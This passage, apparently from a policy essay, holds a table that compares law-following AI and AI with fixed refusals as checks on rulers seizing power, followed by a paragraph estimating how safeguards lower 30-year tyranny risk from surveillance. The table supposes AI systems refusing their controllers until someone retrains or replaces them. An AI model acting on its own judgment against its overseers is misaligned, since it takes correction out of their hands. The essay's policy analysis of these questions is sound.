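| AI that follows current law | Fails | Fails if the decree is valid | Obstructs only illegal seizures of power |
| AI with fixed refusals | Holds until someone retrains or replaces it | Holds until someone retrains or replaces it | Survives only if the ruler cannot control training |

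Safeguards that make abuse harder without preventing it can be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a standing surveillance system carried about a 6 per cent risk of tyranny over 30 years, compared with 3 per cent from waiting for a crisis. If safeguards halved the yearly risk, the system's 30-year risk would fall to about 3 per cent, roughly the same as waiting. The benefit would be smaller if a later government removed the safeguards, as Congress did in 2006 with most of the PATRIOT Act's expiry dates.
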